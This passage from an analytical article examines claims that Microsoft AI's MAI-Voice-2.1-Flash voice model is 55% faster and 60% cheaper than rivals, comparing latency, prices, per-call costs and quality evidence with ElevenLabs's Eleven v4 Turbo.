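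That would be an odd upgrade, especially as Microsoft AI advertises MAI-Voice-2.1 as having low latency, so the older Flash model is an unlikely baseline. This isn't conclusive, because "twice as fast" in July may have referred to how much audio the model generates per second rather than how soon it starts.

OpenRouter will stop serving the old model on 31 December. Its users can move to the new Flash model without paying more, and they gain eight languages.

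### The match with Eleven v4 Turbo

ElevenLabs launched two text-to-speech models on 28 September. Eleven v4 is the more expressive one, and v4 Turbo is the faster version for voice agents. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, give v4 Turbo a median inference latency of about 100 milliseconds. This is exactly the delay that the first meaning of "55% faster" requires:

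(100 − 45) / 100 = 55% less delay

Three other details support the match. Both companies describe their figures as inference delays, and 李's paraphrase also mentions inference. V4 Turbo was the newest fast model from one of the best-known voice companies, so it was an obvious model to compare against in a launch three days later. Suleyman also named ElevenLabs as a rival, according to second-hand accounts.

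Neither company's published figures include this comparison, and both delays are approximate. Another vendor's model could also take 100 milliseconds, but v4 Turbo is the only candidate so far that gives the right number without adjustment.

The advantage seems to disappear when the delay includes more than inference time. Staniszewski and Dabkowski report that v4 Turbo takes about 150 milliseconds to produce its first speech, and Le Fil IA's launch report gives Microsoft's Flash model an end-to-end delay of 150 milliseconds.

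| | MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash | Eleven v4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Inference delay | about 45 ms | about 100 ms |
| Longer delay reported | 150 ms end to end | about 150 ms to first speech |
| Difference between the two | about 105 ms | about 50 ms |

The longer delays may not cover the same steps. "End to end" probably includes the network, while "time to first speech" may exclude the time the audio takes to reach the customer. If so, a caller would still hear Microsoft's model sooner. If both include the network, the caller would hear the two voices equally soon, and the 55% would make no difference to the conversation. A developer could settle this in an afternoon by sending both models the same sentences from the server that will run the agent.

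The "45 seconds" of audio in Le Fil IA's report may be a mistake for 45 milliseconds of inference, since the article is AI-written and the two delays belong together. It could also be a limit of 45 seconds per request, which would matter more for audiobooks than for phone calls, where replies are short.

The 55% could also come from comparing longer delays. For 150 milliseconds to be 55% shorter, the rival's delay would have to be about 333 milliseconds. In ElevenLabs's chart, competing models range from 262 to 814 milliseconds, so one of them could fit. However, the rival then couldn't be v4 Turbo, and the comparison wouldn't be of inference.

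Either way, both fast models suit phone calls much better than MAI-Voice-2.1. With that model, transcription and speech generation alone would take about 0.68 seconds of a one-second reply.

### What "60% cheaper" implies

If $15 is 60% below a rival's price, the rival charges $37.50 per million characters:

15 / (1 − 0.60) = $37.50

李 writes "about 60%", so the true figure could reasonably be between 55% and 65%, which implies a rival price of roughly $33 to $43 per million characters. Reading a 500,000-character novel aloud would cost $7.50 with Microsoft's Flash model and $18.75 at the rival price implied by exactly 60%.

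Staniszewski and Dabkowski give no price for v4 Turbo, so only the speed figure supports the match with ElevenLabs. The two percentages may also have different baselines. Microsoft could have compared its speed with the fastest rival and its price with a more expensive one. The figures would then look impressive even if Microsoft's model didn't beat any single rival by both margins.

"Comparable models" is also plural, so the 60% could be measured against an average price. If three rivals charged $20, $30 and $62.50, their average would be $37.50, and Microsoft could call a $15 model 60% cheaper than comparable ones. But that model would be only 25% cheaper than the $20 rival, which a careful buyer would compare it with first.

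Microsoft has been more specific at other launches. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), published in November, names a rival in its price comparisons for coding models, for example putting MAI Code 2 at about 40% of the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A buyer can check such a claim against a price list.

The 60% figure may have another meaning, because 李's word 成本 ("cost") can refer to what a customer pays or what it costs to run the model. Microsoft has advertised both kinds of saving. In *MAI-Voice-2-Flash launches today!*, Suleyman called the July model 32% cheaper than MAI-Voice-2 and also mentioned a cut of up to 89% in businesses' costs for GPUs, the chips that run the model. According to a summary of the post, the larger saving applies to Dynamics 365 Contact Center, Microsoft's customer-service software.

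The 60% more likely refers to prices than to computing costs, because a company can easily look up what its rivals charge but rarely knows what they spend on computing. If it did refer to computing costs, the $37.50 would be meaningless, since a model that costs little to run can still have a high price.

### What a complete voice agent would cost

A buyer who needs both transcription and speech should compare the total, because Microsoft is more expensive than ElevenLabs for one and possibly cheaper for the other. Consider a ten-minute call in which the agent talks for half the time, or about 4,500 characters. The ElevenLabs column uses its November transcription price and the unconfirmed $37.50 for speech:

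| | Microsoft | ElevenLabs, if speech costs $37.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Live transcription | 9.0 cents | 3.7 cents |
| Speech | 6.8 cents | 16.9 cents |
| Total | 15.8 cents | 20.5 cents |

At that price, choosing Microsoft would save the buyer about 5 cents per call. A 60% saving on speech would therefore be about 23% of the cost of the two together, excluding the language model.

The totals would be equal if ElevenLabs charged about $27 per million characters for speech. Below that, ElevenLabs would be cheaper overall, even though Microsoft's voice model would still have the lower price. ElevenLabs would also compare better on cost for an agent that mostly listens, because transcription would make up more of the bill. A company could also combine Microsoft's voice model with ElevenLabs's transcription, which would cost only 10.4 cents.

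### Whether the cheaper voice is worse

ElevenLabs has the stronger published evidence on quality. Staniszewski and Dabkowski report that Artificial Analysis ranked Eleven v4 first for text-to-speech, and that listeners in blind tests preferred it to competing models about 75% of the time (from 65% to 81%, depending on the competitor). MAI-Voice-2.1 came out after v4 launched, so it probably wasn't one of those competitors.

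However, v4 holds the first place, and Microsoft's Flash competes with v4 Turbo. Turbo uses the same technology, but a faster version often has lower quality. ElevenLabs reports no separate Artificial Analysis rank for Turbo, and Microsoft AI reports none for either of its voice models. The ranking therefore can't show which of the two fast models sounds better.

Microsoft's own listening test also left out the Flash version and all rivals. Listeners preferred MAI-Voice-2.1 to MAI-Voice-2 in 58.9% of 5,032 judgments, a clear improvement.

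In a second Microsoft test, 4,000 listeners compared synthetic speech with human recordings. 50.3% rated the synthetic voice as equally or more human-like, and 49.7% rated the human recording as more human-like. The result is impressive for synthetic speech, but it doesn't show that the synthetic voice narrowly won, because the first group includes everyone who heard no difference. If 10% of all listeners heard none, only about 40% rated the synthetic voice as more human-like, fewer than the 49.7% who chose the human recording.

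Microsoft AI also combined the results for MAI-Voice-2.1 and the Flash version in this test, so the slower model could have scored above 50% and the Flash version below 50%. Since the 55% and 60% claims are about the Flash version, a buyer would want to see its score separately.

The companies differ more clearly in language support. Eleven v4 and v4 Turbo support more than 90 languages, while Microsoft's two voices support 23. Microsoft's list includes Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese but not Japanese or Arabic, although its batch transcription model handles both. The Flash model's low price is therefore irrelevant to a company that needs speech in Japanese or Arabic.

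Both companies offer control over emotion. With Eleven v4, a writer can add bracketed instructions to the text, such as "laughs" or "said angrily in French accent". Microsoft lists fine-grained emotion control for both of its voices. Emotion control probably matters more for a game or an audiobook than for an agent that reads out appointment times, where a cheaper, plainer voice may be good enough.

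### How this fits Suleyman's statement

The ElevenLabs match makes part of the reported statement more plausible than it first seems. "55% faster than ElevenLabs" fairly describes Microsoft's voice model if it refers to inference speed and v4 Turbo, but it is badly wrong for the transcription model, which delivers its final transcript only 7% sooner than ElevenLabs's competing October model.

Suleyman's July post introduced the older Flash model as "2x faster than MAI-Voice-2 and 32% cheaper". A claim that its successor is "55% faster and 60% cheaper" would follow the same pattern, but the comparison would be with rivals instead of Microsoft's own model.

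Without his exact words from October, it remains uncertain whether he applied the percentages to the transcription model himself.
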